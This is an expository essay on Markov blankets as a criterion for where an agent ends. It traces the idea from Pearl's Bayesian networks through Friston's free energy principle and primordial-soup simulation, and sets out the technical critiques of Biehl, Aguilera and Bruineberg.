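# Markov blankets as a formal criterion for where an agent ends

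## What is a Markov blanket, and what must a criterion for boundaries do?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once their values are known, makes one part of a system statistically independent of the rest. Someone who knows these values can learn nothing more about what lies inside the blanket by looking at what lies outside. The idea comes from computer science, where Judea Pearl and his colleagues used it in the 1980s to reduce the computation needed to reason under uncertainty. Writers on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living systems, have since used it as a formal criterion for where an organism, a mind or a group ends.

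Researchers have applied Markov blankets widely. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022), which criticises the practice, lists disputes over the boundaries of the mind and of living systems, along with work on social organisations, symbiosis, pregnancy and the climate of the whole planet. Whether one statistical definition can support all these uses depends on exactly what it requires, which takes only a little probability theory to explain.

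### Conditional independence

A random variable is anything that can take different values with different probabilities, such as the fall of a coin, the temperature of a machine or the occurrence of an earthquake. Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the odds of the other where they were. They are conditionally independent given a third if the same holds for someone who already knows the third. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write the condition as

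P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all values x and y, and for every value z that has a probability above zero. In words: given z, the chance of x and y together is simply the product of their separate chances.

In a simple example with three yes/no variables, A, B and C, a fair coin determines A. B copies A with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value, and C copies B in the same way. C agrees with A if both copies succeed (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both fail (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree with probability 0.82. Learning that A is "yes" therefore raises the probability that C is "yes" from 0.5 to 0.82. Learning that B is also "yes" raises it to 0.9, and it would be 0.9 whatever A was. Knowing B removes the dependence between A and C, which is what "screening" means.

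When B screens off A from C, A still influences C, but only through B. Once B is fully known, learning A does not help predict C. The relation is symmetric, so given B, learning C does not help infer A either, even though A came first.

### Bayesian networks and colliders

Three variables are easy to handle by hand, but a full table of probabilities for n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ entries. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, thought it implausible that people reason with such a table. He observed that people can usually say easily whether one thing bears on another, even when they are reluctant to put a number on it. A Bayesian network represents these judgements as a diagram. Each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. The arrows cannot form a cycle. Each node has a small table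 of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries from all the tables.

The three copying variables make the simplest network, A → B → C. In this network, A and C are dependent until B is known, and then they are independent. The same is true when B is a common cause, A ← B → C. If both arrows point to B, A → B ← C, then B is a common effect, or collider. In that case A and C start out independent, and learning B makes them dependent.

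For example, suppose you toss two fair coins, and a lamp lights if they match and stays off otherwise. Seeing only the right coin doesn't help you guess the left one, and neither does seeing only the lamp. But if you see both, you can work out how the left coin landed, because it matches the right coin if the lamp is lit and differs from it if the lamp is off.

Pearl's usual example of a collider is a burglar alarm. *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) describes a Mr Holmes, who hears from his neighbour that an alarm is sounding near his house. Driving home, he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and he remembers that an earthquake set the alarm off last time. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, yet the news makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm. Suppose, for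 illustration, that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in a hundred, independently, and that the alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them happens. When Holmes learns of the alarm, he should put the chance of a burglary at about 50%. When he also learns of the earthquake, he should put it back to 1%.

Holmes does not hear the alarm himself and has only his neighbour's call, but evidence about any later effect of a collider also makes the collider's causes dependent. Pearl's general rule for reading independence off a network, which he and his colleagues later named d-separation, takes account of this. A path between two variables is blocked if it passes through a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or through a collider when neither it nor any of its later effects is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are conditionally independent given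 the known variables.

### The blanket of a variable

With that rule, one can ask which variables would screen a given node from everything else in the network. Pearl's 1986 paper called such a set a "screening neighborhood", and by the end of the decade it was called a "Markov blanket". Pearl and his colleagues showed that the node's parents, its children, and its children's other parents (the co-parents) always suffice. The parents screen off whatever lies upstream, and the children screen off whatever lies downstream. The co-parents are needed because a child is a common effect of the node and its co-parents (a collider), so knowing the child makes them all dependent on one another. Including the co-parents in the blanket closes the path that knowing the child opens.

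The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* gives the now-standard version of the alarm example. Burglary and earthquake are the parents of the alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may each phone the owner at work if they hear it. Burglary has no parents. Its only child is the alarm, whose other parent is the earthquake, so burglary's blanket consists of the alarm and the earthquake. John's call has the alarm as its only parent and has no children, so its blanket is just the alarm. Learning that Mary has phoned makes it more likely that John will, unless we already know that the alarm went off.

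The choice of screen matters, because the initial cause may not work as one. *The Certainty Factor Model* points out that calls from Mr Holmes's two neighbours, Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons, stay dependent even if he knows there has been a burglary. The alarm, not the burglary, triggers the calls, so one call is still evidence that the alarm worked.

Bruineberg and colleagues use a slightly richer version of the alarm example, with eight variables. Their alarm reacts to power surges and to movement, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause. The neighbours are Gloria and John, and John's tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when there is no alarm. The Markov blankets in this version differ from those in the simpler one.

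| Variable | Blanket in the usual network | Blanket in Bruineberg and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | alarm, earthquake | movement, cat |
| Alarm | burglary, earthquake, John's call, Mary's call | movement, power surge, John's call, Gloria's call, tinnitus |
| John's call | alarm | alarm, tinnitus |

The two blankets of the burglary have no member in common, even though the two columns differ only in which things somebody thought worth including.

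A group of variables also has a blanket, made up of the parents, children and co-parents of every member, excluding the members themselves. In the eight-variable network, if we group John's call with John's tinnitus, the group's blanket is the alarm. The other five variables (Gloria's call, movement, burglary, cat and power surge) are outside, and are connected to the group only through the alarm. This division into an inside, an outside and a blanket between them reminds people of organisms.

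### Blankets and Markov boundaries

A blanket remains a blanket when variables are added to it. If the alarm screens John and his tinnitus from everything else, then so do the alarm and the burglary together, and so, trivially, does the entire rest of the network. Requiring only a blanket is therefore a very weak condition. A Markov boundary is stricter, because it is a blanket from which no variable can be removed without breaking the screening. Bruineberg and colleagues build this minimality into their definition of a blanket. Pearl and colleagues do not, and they warn that the set of parents, children and co-parents may be larger than necessary.

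One reason is that the drawing depends partly on how somebody made it. Pearl's method builds a network by taking the variables in some chosen order and linking each to the earlier ones it directly depends on. His example is a row of coins and a detector that fires if any coin lands heads. If the coins come first, the network has a single arrow from each coin to the detector, but if the detector comes first, every variable is linked to every other. He suggests that people mostly agree on their networks because they put causes before effects. The independences among the variables are facts about the probabilities, so they don't change with the order, and neither does a Markov boundary, which depends only on them.

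A variable can, however, have more than one Markov boundary. Suppose a light on the alarm is on exactly when the alarm is sounding. In the usual network, knowing the state of either the alarm or the light screens off John's call from everything else, so the call has two boundaries with no member in common. *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) gives a condition, the intersection property, that rules this out. The property holds whenever every combination of values has a nonzero probability. It fails here, where the alarm never sounds with the light off. Multiple boundaries matter in genetics. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* contains a proof that a set of genes predicts a trait as well as possible, without redundant genes, exactly when it is a Markov boundary of the trait. If a trait has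 several boundaries, there are several equally good answers to the question of which genes matter.

### Why look for a statistical boundary at all?

The familiar boundaries of agents are physical, and each works for some cases and fails for others. A membrane marks off a single cell, but a human body has trillions of cells, and none of their membranes is the edge of the person. Skin works better for people, though it also encloses a large population of bacteria and, in pregnancy, a fetus. The skull leaves out the spinal cord and the retinas, which belong to the same nervous system as the brain. An ant colony or a company has no skin. Anatomy also cannot settle whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, because the philosophers who disagree about this all know where the skull is and disagree about whether it matters.

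A statistical criterion might avoid this problem because it does not refer to any particular material. Conditional independence means the same thing for molecules, neurons and employees, so one definition could cover both a bacterium and a trade union, and could in principle be checked against measurements. The criterion also fits the idea that an agent is partly separate from its surroundings but still interacts with them, since a blanket allows influence between the two as long as it all passes through the blanket. The mathematics is part of the appeal too, and Bruineberg and colleagues note that supporters sometimes present the formal apparatus as a replacement for older philosophical arguments. The definition works for examples like burglar alarms, but that does not show it can replace those arguments.

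### Five tests

To earn it, Markov blankets would have to pass at least five tests.

*For the criterion to apply, real systems must have Markov blankets.* The examples above were built so that the screening is exact. If C instead copied B with probability 0.9 when A is "yes" and 0.89 when A is "no", B would no longer screen C from A, and the blanket would have to include A. Living things have many such small dependencies. They also perceive and act in a continuous loop, but the arrows of a Bayesian network cannot form a loop. Bruineberg and colleagues remark that the usual diagram of an organism and its environment is for this reason not a Bayesian network, so using the recipe of parents, children and co-parents there needs a new justification.

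*Boundaries must not depend on who is describing the system.* In the burglary example, the blanket changed when somebody added the cat to the model. This is acceptable in a tool for reasoning, because a modeller should include whatever helps with the question at hand and leave out the rest. But an animal's boundary does not move when a biologist adds a variable to a dataset. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a blanket in a model and a blanket as a border in the world are two different concepts, and that the second needs its own defence.

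*A criterion must yield few enough boundaries to choose between, and those boundaries must keep up with change.* Eight variables form 254 groups, excluding the empty group and the whole set, and every one of these groups has a blanket of some kind. A body described molecule by molecule has more groups than anyone could list, so a criterion must provide a way to identify which one is the organism. It must also work over time. An animal breathes, eats and sheds skin, so a molecule that is part of it one day may not be part of it the next. A boundary defined by a fixed list of molecules would keep tracking those molecules after they had left the animal.

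A criterion for boundaries must separate agents from other things. By an agent, people usually mean something that acts on its surroundings for ends of its own. The alarm is the blanket for John and his tinnitus, and the movement is the blanket for the burglar and the cat, because they affect the rest of the network only through it. The burglar and the cat together are not an agent, but the mathematics does not distinguish them from John and his tinnitus.

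A criterion for boundaries must give usable verdicts on persons and groups, because people disagree about cases such as a pregnant woman and her fetus, a patient and an implant, or a firm and its contractors. A usable verdict is one that somebody could work out from data they could realistically obtain. It should also be able to contradict the analyst's expectations. If the analyst has to decide which variables belong to the firm before starting the calculation, the result only restates the analyst's opinion in formal terms.

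It is hard to pass all five at once, because passing one can make another harder to pass. Accepting approximate screening makes it possible to find blankets in many more real systems, but it also leaves more blankets to choose between and a tolerance to justify. Adding further conditions, such as that the inside must repair itself or pursue a goal, may narrow the candidates to the right agents. But those conditions would then be what distinguishes agents from the other candidates, and justifying them would take arguments that go beyond the definition of a Markov blanket.

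## How does the free energy principle turn a Markov blanket into the edge of an agent?

According to the free energy principle, one can describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as minimising a bound on how improbable its sensory states are. To use the principle, one must first say where the system ends, and Friston does this with a Markov blanket. He set out the construction for living things in *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013), and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. They divide everything into four kinds of state and restrict which kinds may drive which. From these restrictions they derive screening, and they interpret the states inside the blanket as beliefs about the states outside it.

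### Four kinds of state

A state here is any quantity that changes over time, such as a position, a voltage or a chemical concentration. Internal states lie inside the blanket and external states lie outside it. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states act on, and active states, which internal states act on. Friston usually illustrates this with a single cell. Its contents are the internal states, the surface of its membrane is the sensory states, and the protein filaments just under the membrane, which help the cell move and keep its shape, are the active states. He applies the same scheme to brains, with sensation and action in place of the membrane and the filaments.

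*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system with four equations. Each gives a state's rate of change as the sum of a "flow" f, which depends on the current values of certain states, and random noise ω.

| States | Rate of change | What drives them |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η | external, sensory and active states |
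| Sensory (s) | f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s | external, sensory and active states |
| Active (a) | f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a | sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal (μ) | f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ | sensory, active and internal states |

External states never directly drive internal or active states, and internal states never directly drive external or sensory states. External states can therefore affect internal states only through sensory states, and internal states can affect external states only through active states. Influence can still run in a loop, from external to sensory to internal to active states and back to external states. A Bayesian network could not allow this loop, but here each influence runs from one moment to the next, so no state has to cause itself.

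The equations do not specify which real quantities belong in which row. The analyst has to decide that the membrane is sensory and the filaments are active, and this is the first of several choices.

### Screening at an instant and over a history

Whether a blanket screens the inside from the outside depends on the probabilities of the states, which can change from moment to moment. Friston and his co-authors point out that a thing defined by them might exist only for an instant. They avoid this problem in two ways, which lead to two definitions of a blanket.

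One is to assume that the system has settled into a steady state, in which the long-run probability of each state no longer changes. Friston's 2013 paper makes a related assumption, that the system is ergodic: the share of time it spends in a state, over a long enough run, equals the probability of finding it in that state at a random moment. A steady-state blanket is one that satisfies

P(η, μ | s, a) = P(η | s, a) P(μ | s, a)

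where P is this long-run distribution and all four kinds of state are taken at the same instant.

The other way is to use whole histories. If η[τ] stands for everything the external states did up to time τ, and x₀ for the condition in which the whole system started, a path blanket is one that satisfies

P(η[τ], μ[τ] | s[τ], a[τ], x₀) = P(η[τ] | s[τ], a[τ], x₀) P(μ[τ] | s[τ], a[τ], x₀)

A system can have a path blanket without having a steady-state blanket. Suppose the blanket is a coin that someone tosses every second, and two lights, one inside and one outside, each show the result of the previous toss. The lights always match, and the latest toss is independent of what they show, so it does not screen one from the other. But someone with a record of every toss, and of how the lights started, already knows what both lights showed at every moment, so they learn nothing new about one light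 by looking at the other.

The path blanket follows from the four equations if the sources of noise are independent of one another and the inside and the outside never both drive the same blanket variable. The flows account for part of each change in the system and noise supplies the rest, so a complete history of the system is as probable as the noise it required. Because the noises are independent, this probability is a product of four factors, one for each row of the table. The factors for the external and sensory states do not involve μ, and the factors for the active and internal states do not involve η. Once the histories of s and a are known, the product therefore splits into a part about the outside and a part about the inside, which is what conditional independence requires. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) reaches the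 result in essentially this way, without assuming a steady state.

If external states η and internal states μ both drive the same blanket variable, that variable's factor in the joint probability contains both and does not split into separate terms for η and μ. For example, if the speed of a patch of membrane is the push from inside minus the push from outside, anyone who knows the speed and the inside push can work out the outside push. The speed is a collider, a variable with two causes, like an alarm that both burglaries and earthquakes set off.

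Some statements of the theory don't rule this out. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) divide a system into inside, boundary and outside. They let the flow of the boundary depend on both the inside and the outside, and conclude that the boundary is a path blanket. In general, that conclusion holds only if each individual boundary variable takes its input from one side.

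A steady-state blanket needs more conditions. Friston and his co-authors split the flow into a part that moves towards more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. They derive the steady-state blanket for systems in which the circulating part does not couple the internal and active states to the sensory and external ones. Beck and Ramstead note that systems with a path blanket do not generally have a steady-state blanket. Researchers disagree about whether real systems meet the conditions for either.

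### Reading the inside as beliefs about the outside

Up to this point, the construction concerns only influence and probability. The next step introduces the vocabulary of perception. For any given history of the blanket, there is a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories. If different blanket histories always lead to different internal histories, then the internal history identifies the blanket history, and with it the distribution over what is happening outside. Friston and colleagues therefore treat the internal history as encoding that distribution, which they write as q:

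q(η) = P(η | s, a)

They call q a "Bayesian belief", by which they mean only a probability distribution. Suppose a bacterium has a receptor that is usually on in sugary water, and a chemical builds up inside the bacterium while the receptor is on. A biologist who knew the long-run statistics could measure the chemical, infer what the receptor had been doing, and work out how likely the water is to be sugary. The chemical's level encodes this probability much as the height of mercury in a thermometer encodes temperature.

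The encoding is a stipulation, as Friston and colleagues say themselves, and they note that one could swap the labels "internal" and "external" and say that the outside tracks the inside. In their paper on path integrals, Friston and his co-authors add that only the blanket can be observed, so the most anyone can say is that it "looks as if" the inside is inferring the outside.

### Variational free energy

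Variational free energy, F, combines a measure of how well the belief fits with a measure of how unusual the system's own states are:

F(s, a, μ) = D[q(η) ‖ P(η | s, a, μ)] − ln P(s, a, μ)

P(s, a, μ) is the probability of the system's own states, meaning its blanket and internal states together. Their surprisal is −ln P(s, a, μ), which is higher the less probable they are. P(η | s, a, μ) is the distribution over external states that Bayes' rule gives when the system's own states are known. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief q is from that distribution. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprisal, which is why free energy is a "bound" on improbability.

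The bacterium can serve as an example if we leave out its active and internal states, so that the surprisal is just that of the receptor's state. Suppose the water is sugary 90% of the time, and the receptor is on 80% of the time in sugary water and 20% of the time in plain water. The receptor is then on 74% of the time overall, so the surprisal when it is off is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. Bayes' rule puts the chance that the water is sugary when the receptor is off at 69%. A belief that still puts it at 90% has a divergence of about 0.12, which makes F about 1.47. Revising the belief to 69% lowers F to 1.35, the lowest any revision can reach. If the bacterium swims until the receptor comes on, and the belief changes to match, F falls to 0.30. Active inference treats perception as lowering free energy by revising beliefs, and action as lowering it by changing what the receptor senses.

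Friston's argument that real systems lower their free energy relies on the steady state. Noise constantly scatters a system's states. If their long-run distribution nevertheless stays the same, the flow must on average carry them back towards the more probable ones. Friston, Sengupta and Auletta (2014), in *Cognitive Dynamics*, write this for the internal states as

f_μ(s, a, μ) = (Γ − Q) ∇_μ ln P(s, a, μ)

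where ∇_μ ln P(s, a, μ) is the direction in which the log probability rises most steeply, Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q adds the circulation. The active states follow an equation of the same form. Friston compares the resulting motion to walking up a winding mountain path.

This equation contains a probability but no belief. The belief is introduced by defining q as the distribution that Bayes' rule gives, which makes D zero and F equal to the surprisal. Moving towards more probable states is then the same as lowering free energy. The step in which the bacterium corrected a mistaken belief never happens here, because the definition rules out mistaken beliefs. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from ordinary variational inference, a statistical method in which reducing the divergence is the whole task. They argue that the link to inference is still more than a manner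 of speaking, because the most likely paths of such a system match those of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy data.

The same paper calls the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and says that nobody could falsify it as a mathematical statement. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) cautiously states that, under suitable assumptions, one can describe systems that maintain themselves as if they minimised variational free energy.

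### Self-evidencing

In Bayesian statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability the model gives the data. As de Vries explains, a model has high evidence if it predicts the data accurately with little change to its prior beliefs. We can apply this to a system by treating its long-run habits as the model and its current states as the data. The evidence is then P(s, a, μ), and low surprisal means high evidence. A system that keeps returning to its usual states is, in this sense, gathering evidence for a model of itself. Friston and his colleagues call this "self-evidencing".

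For example, human body temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C. A person at 35 °C is in an improbable state for a living human, and shivering brings them back to a probable one. In the theory's terms, shivering raises the evidence for the model that describes a living human, although neither the person nor any part of them has to consider that model.

### The simulated soup

Friston's 2013 paper also contains a simulation he calls a "primordial soup". He wanted to show that blankets arise on their own wherever forces have a short range. He reasoned that if two things are too far apart to affect each other directly, whatever lies between them must form a blanket.

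The soup consists of 128 particles that move in two dimensions. Each also has three "electrochemical" quantities, which follow the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic behaviour, and respond to the average values among all particles within a distance of one. The particles repel each other strongly at close range, but those whose electrochemical quantities are in step also attract each other more weakly. Friction slows the particles down, and a pull towards the centre keeps them together. The electrochemical quantities change quickly in most particles and slowly in a few. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of the particles from influencing others electrochemically.

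Friston chose all these features, and he describes his choice of the Lorenz equations as somewhat arbitrary. He reports that some settings make the soup behave like a gas, some make it behave like a crystal, and some produce violent collisions that never settle down. For most settings, he says, the soup settles after about 1,000 simulated seconds, and the run he analyses lasted 2,048 seconds.

The simulation produces moving particles, but it does not label any of them as inside or outside. Friston found a boundary as follows:

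1. He drew a network, recording a coupling between two particles if they came within range at least once in the last 256 seconds. The result is a matrix A of ones and zeros, in which the column for each particle marks the particles it influences. The length of the window and the "at least once" rule are both his choices.
2. He calculated B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA. A gives each particle's children, Aᵀ its parents, and AᵀA its co-parents, so B applies Pearl's recipe for a blanket to every particle at once.
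3. He chose an inside. The principal eigenvector of B gives each particle a score for how strongly it belongs to the most densely connected cluster, and Friston stipulated that the eight particles with the highest scores were internal. He gives no reason for choosing eight, and a different number would generally have produced a different blanket.
4. He traced the blanket, which consists of all the other particles that B links to any of the eight. He called those that external particles influence sensory, and the rest active. This left 82 external particles, so the blanket had 38 members.

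The recipe includes co-parents in the blanket, so an external particle and an internal one never drive the same blanket particle, as the path blanket requires. Friston inferred from the network that the blanket screened the inside from the outside, but he did not measure whether it did. Bruineberg and colleagues criticise this kind of step as confusing a model with the world.

The eight internal particles lay close together with the blanket around them, and the active particles supported the sensory ones from beneath. Friston compares this arrangement to a cell with its internal skeleton. The particles that could not influence others had moved to the edge of the soup, and none of them ended up internal in any of his simulations. The scoring makes this less surprising, because a particle that influences nothing has no children, and therefore no co-parents, which lowers its score.

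Friston next tested whether the inside carried information about the outside. He took the main patterns in the electrochemical activity of the internal particles over the last 512 seconds and used them to predict the movement of each external particle. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time. Five external particles had a stronger statistical link to the inside than any particle did in the reversed analysis. The external particle he could predict best was the farthest from the inside.

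Friston puts the probability of getting five by chance at 0.00052. A binomial calculation with his threshold of 1 in 82 gives that figure for six or more particles, and about 0.003 for five or more. Both figures assume that the external particles move independently, although they push and pull one another. Even if the link is real, it does not show that the blanket screens the inside from the outside, because two sets of particles that interact through a third will usually be correlated whether or not the third screens them. To test for screening, Friston would have had to check that the correlation disappears once the blanket's history is known. He also notes that his test leaves open whether the inside was predicting events outside or causing them.

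In the last experiment, Friston disabled the active, sensory or internal particles by preventing them from influencing others electrochemically, and followed each version for 512 seconds. Without interference, the inside and the blanket kept their arrangement. When he disabled the active particles, they left the interior, and sensory particles moved in. When he disabled the sensory particles, they drifted outwards. Disabling the internal particles did the most damage, because they quickly passed out through the blanket. He calls these results the "effective death of biological self-organization".

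The way he built the soup suggests a simpler explanation. He made the attraction between particles depend on whether they are in step, and they get in step by influencing one another. Cutting off that influence weakens the attraction that holds the cluster together, so the cluster could fall apart whether or not it infers anything. He also doesn't report disabling a similar number of external particles for comparison.

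### From blanket to boundary

Friston concludes that life may be "an inevitable and emergent property of any (ergodic) random dynamical system" that has a Markov blanket. He suggests that the surface of a cell may be a blanket, but that a candle flame cannot have one because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Beck and Ramstead disagree with him about flames because they allow the members of a blanket to change over time.

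Other papers apply the idea to organisms in general. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* says that any biological organism will have a Markov blanket, which can describe the organism's boundary. According to *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, one can view any self-organising biological system as "generating and maintaining Markov blankets at multiple scales". These blankets are nested, for example a cell's within an organ's and an organ's within an animal's. *The Markov blankets of life* adds that an organism's blankets need not match its physical edge and may include parts of its environment.

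Some claims go beyond living things. Friston and colleagues consider the case in which internal and external states do not directly influence each other, so their histories are independent given the blanket's history. They take this to be "a necessary and sufficient condition for something to exist", in the sense of being distinguishable from everything else. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) uses the path blanket to define any object of study, including a person, as a set of internal states and their blanket. On this definition, the blanket is part of the person, and the person ends where the blanket meets the external states.

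Friston and his co-authors define things in this way because they start with only a probabilistic description of the world, and they argue that conditional independence is the only way to separate a thing from its boundary in such a description. This is a good reason for anyone who has decided to use only probabilities, but a biologist also knows about membranes, metabolism and reproduction, and may want to use them. Beck and Ramstead, who support the free energy principle, say that a blanket indicates only a possible way of dividing a system into two interacting parts. They add that most work on the principle assumes from the start that a blanket exists and where it is.

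The claim that a system ends when it loses its blanket can be either a definition or a causal claim. If a thing is defined as whatever has a blanket, it stops existing when it loses the blanket, and no experiment is needed to show this. Friston makes a causal claim about what holds a structure together when he describes the disabled soup as undergoing "structural disintegration as the integrity of the Markov blanket is lost". Supporting the same claim about organisms would require measuring the screening in a living cell and showing that the cell dies because the screening fails. Friston did not measure the screening even in the soup, where he had a complete record of every particle.

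## Do physical systems have the Markov blankets the theory needs?

Friston assumed that the blanket in his simulated soup screened the inside from the outside, because the two never affected each other directly. That inference is sound in a Bayesian network, where each variable takes a single value. It can fail in a system that changes over time, and three variables are enough to show why.

### Three variables in a row

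Take again the bacterium whose receptor responds to sugar by making a chemical build up inside, and suppose that nothing acts in the other direction. The sugar is the outside (η), the receptor is the blanket (b) and the chemical is the inside (μ). If each symbol stands for how far that quantity is from its average, a simple set of equations is

dη/dt = −η + ω_η

db/dt = −b + η + ω_b

dμ/dt = −μ + b + ω_μ

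The first term on the right of each line makes the quantity drift back towards its average. The ω terms are independent noise, just strong enough to give each quantity a variance of 1 when nothing else affects it. The remaining terms are the sugar's influence on the receptor and the receptor's influence on the chemical.

This system settles into a steady state in which the variables follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For such variables, the receptor screens the sugar from the chemical only if their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together, is zero for someone who knows the receptor's state. The covariance of sugar and receptor fades at rate 2, because each of them fades at rate 1. The sugar's influence replenishes it at a rate equal to the sugar's variance, which is 1, so it settles at 1/2. By the same reasoning, the covariance of sugar and chemical settles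 at half of that, or 1/4. The receptor's variance comes to 3/2, and its covariance with the chemical to 7/8. Subtracting the part that the receptor accounts for leaves

cov(η, μ | b) = 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) ÷ 3/2 = −1/24

The result is small but not zero, so the receptor's present state does not screen the chemical from the sugar. It is negative because, when the receptor is at its average level and the sugar is high, the sugar has probably been pushing the receptor up from a lower level. The chemical reflects the receptor's level a little while ago, so it is probably low. Given a complete record of the receptor, the sugar level would add no information about the chemical, because the receptor takes its input from one side only. The path blanket therefore holds.

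If neighbours in the row instead affect each other equally, with strength 1/2 in each direction, like three metal blocks that exchange heat, the covariance of outside and inside is 1/2. The middle block has variance 2 and covariance 1 with each of the others, so it accounts for 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1/2, which is all of that covariance, and the steady-state blanket is exact. The path blanket now fails, because both sides drive the middle block, which makes it a collider.

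| Row | Covariance of outside and inside | Given the blanket's present value | Given the blanket's whole past |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, strength 1 | 1/4 | −1/24 | 0 |
| Two-way, strength 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | about −0.05 |

In both rows, the outside and the inside influence each other only through the middle, if at all. Whether the middle screens them off from each other depends on the direction of the influences and on the definition of a blanket.

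### Two conditions under one name

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) points out that the early literature on the principle used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. In Friston's 2013 paper, the term meant a restriction on which kinds of state may directly influence which others. In later papers by Friston and his colleagues, it meant that internal and external states are independent, given the blanket states, in the system's long-run distribution. The critique proves that neither condition implies the other.

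Their first counterexample has one variable of each kind. Each variable decays at rate 1, and every influence that the restriction permits has strength −2/3. The forbidden influences are all absent, but the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 once the sensory and active variables are known. They add that if one holds some of the couplings fixed and varies the others, screening is exact only at a few isolated values. For the opposite case, they let the internal and external variables influence each other directly and find a strength at which the resulting dependence cancels out. The sensory and active variables then screen perfectly, despite the direct influence between inside and outside. Finding screening in data is therefore not enough to show that a system is causally separate from its surroundings.

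Biehl and colleagues also break Friston's 2013 argument into six steps, from the restriction on influence to the claim that internal states appear to perform Bayesian inference. They find that three of these steps can fail even in systems that meet both blanket conditions:

- Friston rewrites the flow of the internal and active states so that each depends only on how probability changes along its own direction. This leaves out the circulation between different kinds of state, which is not zero in general.
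- He asserts that there is always a belief about the outside, fixed by the internal states alone, whose free energy the flow reduces. Biehl and his co-authors construct systems in which no such belief exists.
- He argues that the flow leaves the gap between this belief and the correct Bayesian answer unchanged, so the gap must be at its minimum, and therefore zero. But a clock that is always ten minutes slow has an error that never changes either. In one of their examples, the gap can be as large as one likes.

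Later versions of the theory avoid the last two problems by tying the belief to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket. Biehl and his co-authors accept that their counterexamples do not apply to this version, but they think it changes the theory. One calculates the most likely internal state from the blanket, so it is unclear in what sense the actual internal state encodes the belief. If the screening is exact, the internal state cannot predict the outside any better than the blanket does.

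They also examine a version that combines the 2013 restriction with a ban on most circulation between kinds of state. They show that sensory states then cannot directly drive internal states, and active states cannot directly drive external ones. The four kinds form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. External states can influence internal states only through active states, which makes the names "sensory" and "active" hard to justify.

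Biehl and his co-authors dispute the claim that the existence of a Markov blanket implies an agent that minimises free energy. These problems don't affect models in which a researcher simply assumes such an agent, and Biehl and his co-authors don't claim that the problems can't be fixed.

### How common is exact screening?

A few counterexamples could be exceptions. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, therefore studied a whole class of systems, linear ones with weak couplings, in which they could calculate the long-run distribution. They kept the restriction on influence and asked which couplings also give a steady-state blanket. With one variable of each kind and noise of strength 1, the dependence that remains is approximately

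H_ημ ≈ −¼ (C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa)

where C_ηs is the strength with which the sensory state drives the external one, and so on. Screening is exact only when H_ημ is zero. The formula leaves out products of three or more couplings. What it shows is that the trouble starts when one blanket variable drives both sides.

This situation is ordinary for an animal. A hand's position affects both the objects it touches and the signals that reach the brain. If the hand drives both with strength c, and nothing acts back on it, the covariance of the object and the signal is c²/2. Knowing where the hand is now only halves this, to c²/4, because the object and the signal still reflect where the hand was a moment ago, which can't be fully inferred from its present position. The covariance is halved however small c is, so when couplings are weak, the remaining dependence is small mainly because there was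 little to begin with.

The one-way row comes closer to having a Markov blanket when its couplings are weak. At strength 0.1 instead of 1, the covariance of sugar and chemical is 0.0025, and conditioning on the receptor reduces it to about −0.000006. Aguilera and colleagues likewise list weakly coupled one-way loops among the exceptions, along with systems whose couplings are perfectly symmetric. But they think symmetry is a poor model of life, because living things maintain a difference between inside and outside through asymmetric exchanges of energy and matter. They conclude that the theory's requirements hold only in a "very narrow space of parameters".

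The word "narrow" needs some care, because almost any exact independence is rare when coupling strengths are chosen at random from a continuous range. The probability that a given quantity is exactly zero is then usually nil. The size of the remaining dependence is more informative, and in the examples above it ranges from negligible to half.

In the same paper, Aguilera and his co-authors raise a separate objection to the step from blankets to inference. Friston averages the system's rates of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, and uses this average as a guide to how the most likely state evolves. Aguilera and his co-authors show that the average differs from the most likely state's actual rate of change even in linear systems, because it discards the history that brought the system to where it is. Later papers claim only that systems look, on average, as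 if they are performing inference. Aguilera and his co-authors compare this to the claim that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next.

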